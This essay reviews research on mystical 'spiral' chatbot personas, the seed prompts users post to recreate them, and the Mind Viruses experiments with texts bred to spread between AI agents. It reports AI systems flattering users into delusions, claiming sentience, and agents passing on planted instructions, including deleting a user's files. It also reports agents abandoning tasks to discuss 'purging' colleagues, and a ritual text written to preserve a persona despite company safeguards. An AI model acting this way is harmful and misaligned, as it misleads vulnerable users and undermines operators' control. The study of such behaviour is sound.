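Much of the later coverage draws on Lopez. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* summarises a *Rolling Stone* article that itself used her work. Gizmodo also quotes something she does not discuss, the welcome message of a Reddit forum called r/EchoSpiral, which greets people for whom the model "stops behaving like a tool" and starts to behave like a mirror. The message shows that the forum exists and what it tells newcomers, but not how many people joined or whether anyone found a seed there. Gizmodo also reports that Lopez rejected the word "cult" when speaking to *Rolling Stone*, saying that the AI systems were not coordinating with one another and that people were organising themselves around the chats. This attributes more of the activity to people than her phrase about personas that "orchestrate" projects does. The CivAI article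 is also her work, so it does not independently confirm her account.

Users' own accounts are the best independent source, although Lopez selected most of the users she quotes. The person who made the sigil wrote a long account, and CivAI quotes several other users from Reddit. One apologised for earlier posts, and another described believing for six months that a chatbot might be conscious. These accounts support the steps from chat to persona to post, but contain much less about passing seeds to other people.

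Researchers at AI companies and elsewhere have studied the chats separately from the Reddit posts. Anthropic found that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, the conversation often drifts towards spirituality and consciousness, sometimes with rows of spiral symbols. A benchmark called Spiral-Bench tests how models respond to a curious user, played by another model, who gradually adopts delusional beliefs. Both provide evidence about what models tend to write, but not about what happens when a user copies a prompt from somebody else.

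Lopez's files may be the most useful material for tracing descent. She has been keeping an encrypted archive of spores and accepts more through an online form. One reader proposed a private dataset that researchers could share while keeping the texts out of training data. If it recorded the date and origin of each item, such a collection could do for these prompts what VanArsdale's archive does for luck letters. It would also need to include seeds, since most people make a spore only to keep their own persona.

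## What a seed prompt passes on and what the model supplies

Suppose a user finds a 200-word seed on Reddit, pastes it into a new chat and gets a character that writes 5,000 words about spirals, recursion and awakening. The character sounds much like the one that wrote the seed. Some of this likeness may come from the seed. The rest comes from the model, which was trained on a lot of mystical writing and might have responded to many other prompts in the same voice. The more the model contributes, the less reason there is to call the new persona a copy of the old one.

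### Sperber's conditions for replication

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised this problem for memetics in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He argued that researchers could find very similar items, trace the causes that link them, and still not have a case of memetic inheritance. The blog post *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010), which disagrees with him, quotes his three minimum conditions for saying that B replicates A. In slightly different words, they are:

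1. A helps to cause B, though background conditions may contribute too.
2. B resembles A in the respects that matter.
3. The process that produces B gets the information behind this resemblance from A.

The third condition rules out much that looks like copying. One person's laughter can set off another's, and the two laughs sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014), Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber say that in such cases the first person's behaviour acts as a trigger, not a model. Sperber also imagined asking people to redraw a shape from memory. They would do badly with a random drawing but well with a five-pointed star, because they would recognise the star and draw it from what they already know.

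A photocopied luck letter meets all three conditions. The photocopier contains no information about luck letters, so the copy's statement that Welch lost his wife after 51 days can only have come from the original. A typist is a mixed case, because she takes the 51 days from the page but would correct a misspelt word from her own knowledge.

Pasting a seed copies its text exactly, but the character is harder to classify as a copy. Claidière and colleagues point out that a child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to work out its meaning from clues, such as a terrier in front of her, and from what she already knows. A model likewise receives the seed's exact words and builds the character from them using its training.

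How much the seed has to contribute depends on what the model tends to do anyway. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities, so if a model can readily play about a thousand characters, a text needs to supply only ten bits to select one of them. It needs even fewer for a character that the model adopts easily. A feature that the model would almost never invent, such as a rare name combined with a made-up prayer, has to come from the seed. A persona can therefore be a copy in some respects and not in others, so researchers have to check the third condition for each feature.

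The 2010 blog post objects that people must have copied the star when they first learned to draw one, so the copying happened earlier. Likewise, a language model's mystical style descends from things people wrote, but those texts are in the training data, and the seed only prompts the model to use the style. *More Memetic Misunderstandings*, a defence of memetics, offers a better reply to Sperber's use of laughter. It points out that DNA does not pass on hairstyles and nobody thinks this refutes genetics, so memetics can survive if imitation does not explain every detail of a laugh. This is fair, but anyone who says that personas are copied still has to name the features that pass from one to the next.

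### Likeness without a common ancestor

Sperber proposes cultural attraction as an alternative to copying. People also rebuild what they receive, and when they rebuild it in similar ways, their versions converge on the same few forms, called attractors. If people only copied, one person's mistake would become the model for everyone who learned from them. Claidière and colleagues give the example of colour words. Human colour vision makes certain reds stand out to nearly everyone, so a child does not take the first thing she hears called "red" as the standard. No shade stands out in this way for words like "crimson", and their meanings vary more from person to person.

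*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* notes that when people in experiments listen to a short story and repeat it to the next person, the original soon falls apart, yet some folktales have lasted for centuries or even millennia. One possible explanation is attraction, because listeners may keep restoring the parts that people find easy to remember. In *What's the matter with memes?*, Aunger concludes that a stable tradition is not evidence of memes, because in models of culture, careless copying can also produce one if people share a preference for certain forms.

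*What are cultural attractors?* sorts the causes of attraction into how people rebuild what they learn, what motivates them, and their surroundings. Chatbots plausibly involve all three. Everyone who uses the same version of a model gets replies from the same weights, so their chats start with far more in common than two human minds do. Users who enjoy a mystical reply are more likely to ask for more, and newcomers to a forum full of such replies learn what to expect.

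Copying and attraction predict different things about mistakes and oddities. The "51 days" in the luck letters survived because later typists had no reason to restore "six days". If personas are copied from one another, a pointless detail in one seed should turn up in the personas it starts and in the seeds those personas write. If personas resemble one another mainly because of attraction, such details should disappear within a step or two, and every lineage should return to spirals and awakening wherever it began.

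### Mystical chats that nobody seeded

The clearest evidence that models produce these themes unaided comes from conversations between copies of the same model. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's tests, for its Claude 4 models. It describes conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 that reached a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor here is a state that a process settles into from many starting points. The idea resembles Sperber's, but applies to one conversation over time rather than to a whole population.

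According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), in over 90 per cent of the conversations the two copies discussed philosophy, thanked each other at length and ended with symbols and very few words. Jake Eaton, interviewing Bowman and Fish about the finding in *Claude Finds God*, read out a line from one transcript that begins "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn". A row of spiral symbols follows it.

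Ko and Geiping mention one possible mechanism, in which each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of what the other has just written, so a small tendency grows. If every reply were 10 per cent more mystical than the one before, the 25th would be nearly ten times as mystical as the first. A user who answers warmly could have the same effect, though nobody has measured this.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment on seven models. In each of five conversations per model, two copies of the model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!" and with no task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the conversations into six phases, the last two of which count as spiritual bliss. Four models reached those phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there: Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek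 V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The other three, Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly did not.

Another part of the same study comes close to a test of a seed. The researchers gave eight models a 171-word prompt, about the length of a seed, built on ideas from contemplative traditions such as emptiness and non-duality. The models then answered a questionnaire about their views of the world. The prompt changed their answers on more than half of the positions in it. Some of the largest changes were toward agreeing that truth is relative, that nature is conscious and that human actions are determined. The six models that the researchers could test without the prompt moved the same way on all three points after a conversation with a copy of themselves.

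Other prompts can have similar effects without any mystical wording. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models regularly claimed to have experiences when researchers prompted them to keep attending to their own processing. Their descriptions of this state were more alike across the three families than their descriptions in any control condition. The models had no persona or seed in common, although they all learned from much of the same writing.

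These studies provide little evidence about GPT-4o, the model Lopez blames for most of the personas. The OpenAI model in the study of seven models was GPT-4.1 nano, one of the three that mostly stayed out of the mystical phases. Ko and Geiping used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. In their experiment, copies of a model debated 20 controversial topics over 20 turns, and each model's replies moved towards a region of its own. Repeated runs of selected settings ended in similar places. They also report a separation score above one for every model, but this is weak support because the score cannot fall below one by construction. It compares the distance to the nearest other model's replies with a model's own spread. The runs do suggest that a model's habits can persist after the topic's influence fades, and that conversations can end in ways other than mysticism.

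In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez believes the spiritual bliss state is an instance of the same phenomenon as the spiral personas, though she is unsure whether the personas share an ideology or only a set of themes. She also asked several models to translate a message that a persona had written entirely in emoji and other symbols, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 all read it as being about cycles or transformation, reflection and breaking free of restrictions. Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to find a meaning. The models that agreed had no key to the code, so the common gist came from what they already associated with the symbols. Lopez judged the fidelity of such messages "rather poor".

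Independent origin might also explain why the man whose long transcript Lopez examined believed others had stolen his rituals. If the model writes similar rituals for people who approach it in similar ways, he could have found close matches that nobody had copied. But he had also promoted his chat online, so others could have copied them.

### Viruses and prions rely on their hosts too

A seed may be more than a trigger even though the model contributes a lot. A virus also relies on the cell's machinery, and Sperber's first condition allows this kind of background contribution. The virus still meets the third condition, because a change in its genes reappears in its offspring.

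Prions, which only refold proteins that the host has already made, are closer to the chatbot case. Aunger counts them as replicators, though Godfrey-Smith doubts that they reproduce at all. The same test applies to them. If a protein could misfold in two ways, and each shape converted other proteins to itself, the difference between the shapes would pass from one protein to the next, even though the host supplied all the material. If the protein could misfold in only one way, the prion would transmit only the fact that conversion had happened.

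A similar comparison is possible between two seed prompts that differ only in whether the character they describe speaks of rivers or of clocks.

| What happens | What the seed passed on |
|---|---|
| Both produce characters who talk about spirals | At most a general mystical style |
| The characters talk about rivers and clocks, but the seeds they write do not mention either | The details, for one step only |
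| The characters talk about rivers and clocks, and so do the characters that their own seeds produce | Details that can accumulate over generations |

Only the last result would give a line of personas the heredity that evolution requires. The middle one is like a scratch on a factory-pressed disc, which affects only that disc.

Aunger also requires that every link in a line of descent be able to do what the original does. He imagines a machine that prints a gene's sequence on paper and another that rebuilds the gene from the printout. He calls this a causal chain but not a line of descent, because the printout cannot do what a gene does. On this view a persona does not replicate through a posted seed, since the post cannot hold a conversation, although the seed's text may replicate when people paste and repost it. Dennett put a very similar case to Godfrey-Smith, in which a laboratory makes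 a couple's child from computer files, and Godfrey-Smith accepted it as reproduction. The two views differ on what to call the process, but neither settles whether the rivers and the clocks survive it.

### Texts bred to spread between agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran something like this comparison over many steps, although with texts they designed to spread. Several of the researchers belong to Anthropic or its fellowship programme. The team worked with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a file system and message one another. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes the agents that adopt it pass it on.

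The researchers deliberately revised their texts over and over, keeping those that spread best. No person passed the texts on, so the experiments leave out the user who has to find a seed interesting enough to paste and post. They can show what happens to a text when one model after another receives it, but not whether seeds spread among people.

In the first set-up, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. One of them began with the mind virus in its instructions and could only send messages. The ideas tested were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI, the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over people. At the end, each agent wrote what mattered to it in a memory file, and a language model scored the file from 0 to 3. Only a score of 3, for clearly advocating the idea, counted as infection.

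The two benign ideas generally spread better than the two harmful ones. A team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales, wrote code for translating their calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though the agents had no email. The idea of AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B agents. Some Gemini agents abandoned their tasks and discussed "purging" colleagues who had not joined, but truly harmful actions were rare. Few agents adopted an idea when the first agent could reach only one other, because that second agent then had to pass it on to the rest.

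The second set-up tested longer chains of transmission. Two agents met and took ten turns each, and the software then erased the conversation, leaving only the files the agents had saved. Each newly infected agent went on to meet others that had never seen the text, for up to ten hops. As with a chain letter, the number of infected agents can keep growing if R is more than 1. R here is the chance of infection at each meeting times the number of new agents that each infected agent meets.

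### Drift, exact copying and resistance

In the chains, the texts that had worked in the teams often passed on only a small or distorted part of their message, so the researchers bred new ones for this setting. Some kept most of their content over many hops. Others lost it but infected new agents just as often as before. A text about AI rights turned into a custom in which agents recorded that they had met and treated each other as real. One that claimed American superiority turned into a reminder that agents depend on a certain kind of computer system.

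The researchers give two reasons for this. Agents merged the text with their standard instructions, which tell them to be helpful. Each agent also put the message in its own words, usually making it more acceptable to agents like itself, which is close to what Sperber means by attraction. The request to pass something on survived while the content changed, much as the luck letters kept the same request while the names in their stories varied.

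Exact copying largely prevented the drift. In a further experiment, four texts asked agents to carry out an action, ranging from saving a harmless advertisement to deleting a user's files. Agents usually passed these on word for word, and infection rates stayed roughly level after a small drop at the second hop. The first agent in each chain infected 61 per cent of those it met. Of the later agents, 88 per cent stored the text in the file that the software loads as instructions at the start of each session, and they infected 55 per cent of those they met. The rest stored it elsewhere and infected only 17 per cent, mostly because they never raised the subject. Overall, later agents infected about 50 per cent, so each would have to meet more than two others for the text to spread.

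The results varied with the model, and a model that resisted one kind of text could accept another.

| Model | AI supremacy, in teams of six | Requests for an action, in chains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread; even the first agent refused |

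Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted the requests for action, though less firmly when its instruction file was nearly empty. More capable models tended to be harder to infect, but GPT-5.4 shows that capability alone does not protect a model. Agents that had work to do were less likely to spread the text than idle ones, mainly because their tasks distracted them.

The strongest protection was a single paragraph in the agent's instructions warning it about self-spreading patterns of thought. Agents with the warning were almost completely immune, even to texts that the researchers had bred to overcome it. In many meetings, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its instructions. Such texts therefore probably don't exploit a deep weakness in the models.

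### The recurring "viral persona"

Many of the bred texts, whatever their subject, used similar language about consciousness, resonance, echoes and networks of "nodes". The researchers call this the "viral persona" and say it resembles the characters Lopez describes and the spiritual bliss state. To find out whether breeding had produced it, they asked a model to write ten new texts for each idea, without any selection. They then repeated the test with a request reworded to avoid terms likely to suggest the themes. The table shows the percentage of texts containing each theme.

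| Theme | New texts | New texts, reworded request | Bred texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 29 | 23 | 22 |
| Protocols and order | 85 | 99 | 93 |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96 | 53 | 99 |
| Invented technical claims | 36 | 75 | 45 |
| Nodes that must be aligned | 86 | 85 | 79 |
| A coming convergence | 50 | 45 | 14 |

Most of the themes were already common before the researchers selected anything, and talk of convergence was rarer in the texts produced by selection. So the model that wrote the texts supplied much of the viral persona, probably because it associates such language with ideas that spread. Other models did the same, with Llama 3.3 a notable exception. It is less clear whether the model supplied the themes of consciousness and persistence, since the task itself involves surviving the erasure of a conversation.

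The themes may still help a text to spread. The researchers had a model rewrite the texts both with and without the themes, to allow for any damage done by rewriting alone. The versions without the themes spread less well on average, particularly the harmful ones, though some still spread well. In Gemma and Qwen models, the researchers also strengthened the internal activity that accompanies the viral themes, and the models then contacted other agents more often. But the themed texts may have urged sharing more strongly, which could explain this result.

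### From direct messages to a social network

Agents in these experiments received the text in private messages from a partner, often with nothing else to do. To get closer to real conditions, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network where, at its peak, tens of thousands of AI agents posted. The texts had to spread through public posts, and the earlier method failed to produce one that did. Agents trusted posts less than private messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. When a post infected an agent, the agent's own posts were too diluted to infect another. Only a version that spread partly as ordinary computer malware had moderate success, and only with Gemini 3 Flash.

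The researchers also looked at activity on the real Moltbook and found several attempts to start a mind virus, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. Most of their experiments used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because these models were easier to infect, so the rates probably overstate what would happen in a mixed population.

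Seeds on Reddit could follow either of the patterns seen in the chains. A user who reposts a seed unchanged preserves its text, as the agents did when they copied word for word. When a user asks a persona to write a new seed, the model retells the old one, and the chains suggest that retellings move towards text the model readily produces. How much a seed can pass on over several steps would depend heavily on how often users do each.

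### A controlled test of seeds

None of these studies compares seeds that people have posted with other mystical texts, and Lopez's informal trials had no such comparison either.

A controlled experiment would need at least four kinds of opening text:

1. Real seeds, collected from many different users.
2. Matched mystical prompts of the same length and style, including any imitation computer code, written by people who have not seen the seeds and have no wish to recreate a particular character.
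3. Plain instructions to the model to attend to its own processing, like those in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*.
4. Ordinary openings, such as a greeting or a practical question.

Each chat should start without memory or custom instructions, and the user's later messages should follow the same script in every chat. The researchers should run the texts on models from several companies, including the GPT-4o versions of spring 2025 if OpenAI can still provide them. Judges who do not know how a chat began should read only the model's replies and use a definition written in advance to decide whether a spiral persona appeared.

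If seeds work half the time and matched prompts work 30 per cent of the time, about 90 chats of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If matched prompts work 40 per cent of the time, the experiment would need nearly 400 of each for the same chance. It should use many seeds, because 90 chats with a single seed would show only how well that one works.

A higher success rate for seeds would show that they are better triggers, but not that they pass on anything specific. To test that, the judges would read replies from 50 chats started with ten different seeds and try to match each chat to its seed. By guessing, they would get about five right, and ten or more only about once in 40 attempts. The researchers should run this test twice, once with the replies intact and once after removing names and phrases that appear word for word in the seed. If the judges succeed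 only with the intact replies, the seed has passed on some wording and perhaps a name, and the model has supplied the rest of the character.

In the last stage, researchers would ask each persona to write its own seed, paste that seed into a new chat, and have the judges try to match the resulting character to the original seed. They would repeat this for several rounds, testing ordinary seeds as the chains tested the bred texts. If the judges' accuracy stayed above chance, that would mean personas can inherit features from one another. If it soon fell to chance while spirals kept appearing, the seeds would be restarting a habit the model already had.

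## Why users post the prompts, and whether "parasite" is the right word

Outside an experiment, a seed reaches a new chat only if one person chooses to post it and another chooses to try it. Someone who received a luck letter spent an hour copying it and paid some postage, but a user who runs a forum for a persona may write posts for months, often for very few readers. Lopez calls many of these personas parasites, and commenters on her post argued at length about whether that word explains why people do this.

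### What Lopez means by parasitism

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez compares the relationship between user and persona to symbiosis, in which two organisms live closely together. When the relationship harms the user, she calls it parasitism. The persona doesn't have to intend harm, since parasites in nature mostly follow their instincts.

Her main reason for the label is that the personas encourage users' false beliefs, including an inflated sense of the users' own status. She also reports that users post less about their earlier interests and that many try to create more personas. The change in what users post about is weak evidence of harm, because a Reddit account shows only part of a person's life, and someone who takes up marathon running may also post about little else.

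Lopez says that many cases are "rather benign" and that psychosis is the exception. The effects she describes range from preventing a suicide to causing one. She still thinks most of the personas are parasitic. She tried to write that most cases are not harmful, but found she could not honestly say so. She compares the personas to *E. coli*, which is mostly harmless or helpful but sometimes causes infections.

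The post contains a second, stricter definition. Lopez writes that feeding a user's false beliefs is only sycophancy until those beliefs also help the personas multiply. Suppose a man loses his job because he spends all night talking to a persona, but he never mentions the persona to anyone. The persona is a parasite by her first definition but not by her second.

She also distinguishes two ways parasitism could arise. In the "emergent" version, the personas happen to have features that keep them going, and users want to bring out such a character and show it off. In the "agentic" version, the persona pursues its own aims. Lopez thinks the emergent version is more likely, and it requires no claim about what a persona wants.

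### People who think they are helping

The commenter nostalgebraist asked what the process is like for the people involved. The personas claim to be conscious and to deserve rights, so someone who believes them might post their messages as a kind of humanitarian aid. That would be misguided altruism, whereas hosts do not usually help their parasites voluntarily. The commenter also pointed out that Lopez's argument relied on users' "delusions" without saying what they were. Lopez replied that she had not wanted to draw hostile attention to individuals or psychoanalyse strangers. A sentence that nostalgebraist quoted as referring to "delusional beliefs" now refers to "false beliefs".

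To show what was missing, nostalgebraist imagined a description of Christianity as an unusual kind of text that infects people. The description would include the large buildings the infected put up, where they read the text aloud to one another, and a detailed analysis of the New Testament's style. But it would leave out the fact that Christians pass the text on because they think it is true.

Another commenter liked the post for leaving beliefs out. On this view, the truth of the claims hardly affects how they spread, because versions claiming that AIs are conscious and deserve rights will spread best whether or not they are true. nostalgebraist agreed that truth matters only as far as it makes a text more persuasive. But texts spread through people's choices, so predicting which texts will spread requires explaining those choices. Even the prediction that claims of consciousness will spread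 best relies on the psychological assumption that people tend to believe such claims and act on them.

nostalgebraist has the better of this exchange. Memetics had the same gap, whereas an account based on belief makes predictions that could fail. People should repost a seed less often if it comes labelled as fiction, and they should stop posting when they stop believing. Lopez reports something like the second. Users who recovered, she says, most often did so after the AI told a lie too blatant to ignore. She gives no count, however.

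Lopez answered that users' consent and good motives are irrelevant to whether a persona is a parasite. She imagined an ant infected with *Cordyceps*, a fungus that changes the behaviour of insects in ways that spread its spores. The ant might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. Cuckoos are a closer comparison. A warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick does what it would do for its own young, but biologists call the cuckoo a parasite because the warbler loses its brood. Whether "parasite" fits a persona therefore depends on the harm to the user, and the user's motive only explains why the copying happens.

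Lopez also doubts that altruism is the whole motive. She thinks most of these users take the personas' quasi-religious outlook at least somewhat seriously and feel hopeful about it, believing that a new era is beginning and that they are special for being part of it early. In her view, the AI "seeded and reinforced" this self-importance.

The two motives should lead to different reactions when a user discovers that strangers have similar personas. Someone who wants to help awakened minds should be pleased to find more of them, while someone proud of a discovery may feel robbed. Lopez mentions users who were upset to find their insights elsewhere and assumed that somebody had leaked or stolen them, which suggests pride in those cases.

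Users may also be looking for community, as Gizmodo's writer supposes most of them are. Forums with one regular poster offer very little of it, so anyone who stays for company probably gets it from the persona.

### What 19 users wrote to their chatbots

Chat logs show what came before the posts that users chose to publish on Reddit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The users, or relatives on their behalf, had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred others. GPT-4o was the model for 81 per cent of the messages where the researchers could identify one.

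The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 28 things to look for, which they call codes. A language model then scored each message from 0 to 10 on every code that applied to it, using the three previous messages as context. To check the scoring, people judged 560 messages, and the model agreed with the majority judgement 78 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were false alarms.

On average, 21.2 per cent of a chatbot's messages claimed or implied that it was sentient. This category is broad and includes "I love you" as well as "I'm self-aware". Such claims appeared in all but one of the logs, and the scoring for this category matched the human majority on 19 of 20 test messages. Mystical themes, such as awakening, recursion and spirals, were more common in the chatbot's messages, appearing in 41.7 per cent of them on average, and in 19.3 per cent of the user's.

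The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so these percentages do not show how often chatbots talk like this to other users.

Users' words support both motives in the argument about altruism. One told the chatbot, "I'm going to stop paying the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here." Another believed that the chatbot was being "tormented". Users often worried that their particular chatbot would be erased. One felt betrayed by the chatbot but decided to stay, because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Others had grand ideas about themselves, including one who claimed to be "the literal god of realness", and the chatbots encouraged this. On average, 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages gave the user or the conversation historic or cosmic importance.

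None of the 28 codes records whether the chatbot urged the user to post or share anything, so the study doesn't measure how often this happened. Three of the 19 case summaries come closest to describing it. One user decided to tell space agencies about a supposed discovery, and the chatbot flattered them for it. Another tried to found a church. A third asked for a ritual text that would keep the chatbot's personality alive despite the company's safeguards, then pasted it into several new chats, revising it as they went. Such a text is called a spore in discussions of spiral personas, and the user came up with the idea of making it.

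After a message in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was also over 50 per cent longer than after a message at the same relative point without such a claim. A persona that claims to be conscious may therefore hold its user's attention, but users who enjoy such talk may both stay longer and prompt more of it. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim sentience within the next three messages.

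### Who leads and who follows

Some readers of Lopez's post questioned whether the AI had caused users' self-importance. One had noticed that people who develop "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that arise during heavy chatbot use, often already saw themselves as neglected geniuses. Another thought the personas were aggravating beliefs like the delusions of grandeur found in schizophrenia.

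Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested the order of events in what appear to be the same 19 people's logs. They assumed that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with every turn. They estimated how strong this effect is and how quickly it fades, separately for the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each party's on itself. The first column of figures gives their estimates, and the other two are calculated from the rates of fading. The unit is the logarithm of the odds, so an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds that a message is delusional.

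| Influence | At first | After one turn | After three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

A user's delusional message very strongly affects the chatbot's next reply but has almost no effect three turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user lasts longer, as the researchers emphasise, but by the time it is the larger of the two, both are small. Delusional conversations continue mainly because each side stays consistent with what it has already said, the chatbot slightly more than the user.

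This fits the view that chatbots reinforce such beliefs better than the view that they plant them, although the study did not look at who first raised each idea. The researchers' model also fitted the logs much worse when they left out the chatbot's influence on the user. That is evidence of influence in both directions, but not proof. If a conversation turned to telepathy, for example, both sides might say more delusional things without either having persuaded the other. An experiment that deliberately encouraged delusions would settle the question but would be unethical.

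### How flattery can mislead a careful reasoner

Users may be misled even if they have no predisposition to it. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts undecided about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds.

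In each round the user voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, it reports one of the two at random. In a flattering reply, it reports the piece of evidence that best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing one if necessary. She assumes that every reply is impartial.

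Each reply multiplies her odds on one side by 1.5, so her certainty rises from 50 per cent to above 99 per cent if that side gets 12 more replies than the other. Once she leans towards the false answer, she voices it more often, so a flattering chatbot supports it more often. When every reply was flattering, half of the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but flattery in one reply out of ten raised the rate noticeably.

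Two remedies helped without solving the problem. The first was to make the chatbot report only true evidence, but it could still choose which evidence to mention. A single piece of evidence points the wrong way 40 per cent of the time, but at least one of two does so 64 per cent of the time. The second was to warn users about flattery, so that they tried to work out how much the chatbot was flattering them. Warned users were misled much less often. Moderate flattery still misled some of them, while constant flattery was easier to detect. Chandra and colleagues mention two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and carried on anyway.

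The simulated user never posts anything. She also has no friends, books or other sources to consult, so the results show that sound reasoning is not a complete defence, but not how often real people go wrong. The model cannot explain why so many users come to the same beliefs about awakening, because flattery strengthens whatever opinion the user voices first. Lopez noticed that a few personas oppose the spiral ideas and seem simply to mirror their users, as the model would predict. The agreement among so many others must have another cause, such as the habits of the underlying language model.

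### Evidence of harm

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. Users themselves submitted 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others submitted 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report and judged that 102 of the 185 described delusions. In 47 of those 102, the person believed that the AI was conscious, and in 50 the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

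| Reported outcome | Share of the 185 reports |
|---|---|
| Social isolation | 56.8% |
| Relationship breakdown | 33.0% |
| Job loss | 16.8% |
| Recovery | 4.3% |

Four of the reports by other people described a death by suicide. The researchers stress that they could not verify the accounts, that people who had suffered harm chose to report it, and that the reports do not show that the chatbots caused it. The recovery figure may also be low partly because people in the middle of a crisis have more reason to contact a support group.

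The form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had said the AI was conscious, alive or real, and whether they had withdrawn from other people. Isolation was 53.9 percentage points more common in these reports than in users' own reports. Direct questions bring out answers that people might not volunteer, but relatives may also have noticed what users missed, or contacted the group mainly about severe cases.

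The study offers little evidence about spiral personas. Only 17 of the 102 people with delusions had mystical or "technospiritual" beliefs, and the researchers did not record whether anyone posted a seed. The study is also not independent of the chat-log studies, which also recruited through the Human Line Project. Together, the studies show that some people have come to serious harm during long involvement with a chatbot, and that they commonly believed the chatbot was conscious. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots on 677 conversation histories from the logs of 18 such users and found that current ones still show behaviour typical of these conversations.

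Benefits are harder to find in this evidence because people rarely write to a support group to say that a chatbot helped them. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did. A therapy program is very different from a spiral persona, but the result shows that long conversations with a chatbot are not inherently harmful.

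When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and a campaign brought the model back within days. This reaction fits either reading, because people grieve for good companions but also miss things they have become dependent on.

### Parasitic, neutral or mutually beneficial

Lopez's two definitions are compatible if we consider the effects on the user and the persona separately. Biologists classify symbiosis this way. It is parasitic if one partner gains at the other's expense, commensal if one gains and the other is unaffected, and mutualistic if both gain. Here, a persona gains if the user's actions lead to more copies of it, whether or not it wants them.

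| | User worse off | User unaffected | User better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's actions produce more copies | Parasitic | Neutral (commensal) | Mutually beneficial |
| No more copies | Harmful, but not parasitic | An ordinary chat | A helpful chat |

A woman who posts seeds for a month, enjoys it and then loses interest belongs in the neutral column. If she made friends through the forum and gave up nothing she valued, her case is mutually beneficial, even if her beliefs about the persona are false. The man who lost his job and told no one about his persona belongs in the bottom left. Many of the 185 reports may belong there too. If he used a spore to restore the persona in new chats, his case would be borderline, because the persona would have more copies but still only one user.

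To place a real case in the table, researchers would have to measure two things that nobody has yet measured together. One is how the user would have fared without the persona. Researchers could recruit heavy chatbot users, some with such a persona and some without, and ask them every month about sleep, work, money and contact with friends. They would need to start early, because people who are already isolated may be more likely to become involved with a persona, and a single survey would then make the persona look like the cause of their isolation. Suitable records from the days in August 2025 when GPT-4o was unavailable would also help, if anyone has them. If users slept better and saw their friends more during those days, dependence would explain their grief better than the loss of something that had been good for them.

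The other is whether the user's actions produced copies, and why. Moore and colleagues could partly answer this with little extra work by adding one code for messages in which the chatbot suggests posting or sharing something and another for messages in which the user proposes it, then checking which tends to come first. Public posts would show whether the user went ahead and whether anyone else reposted the text.

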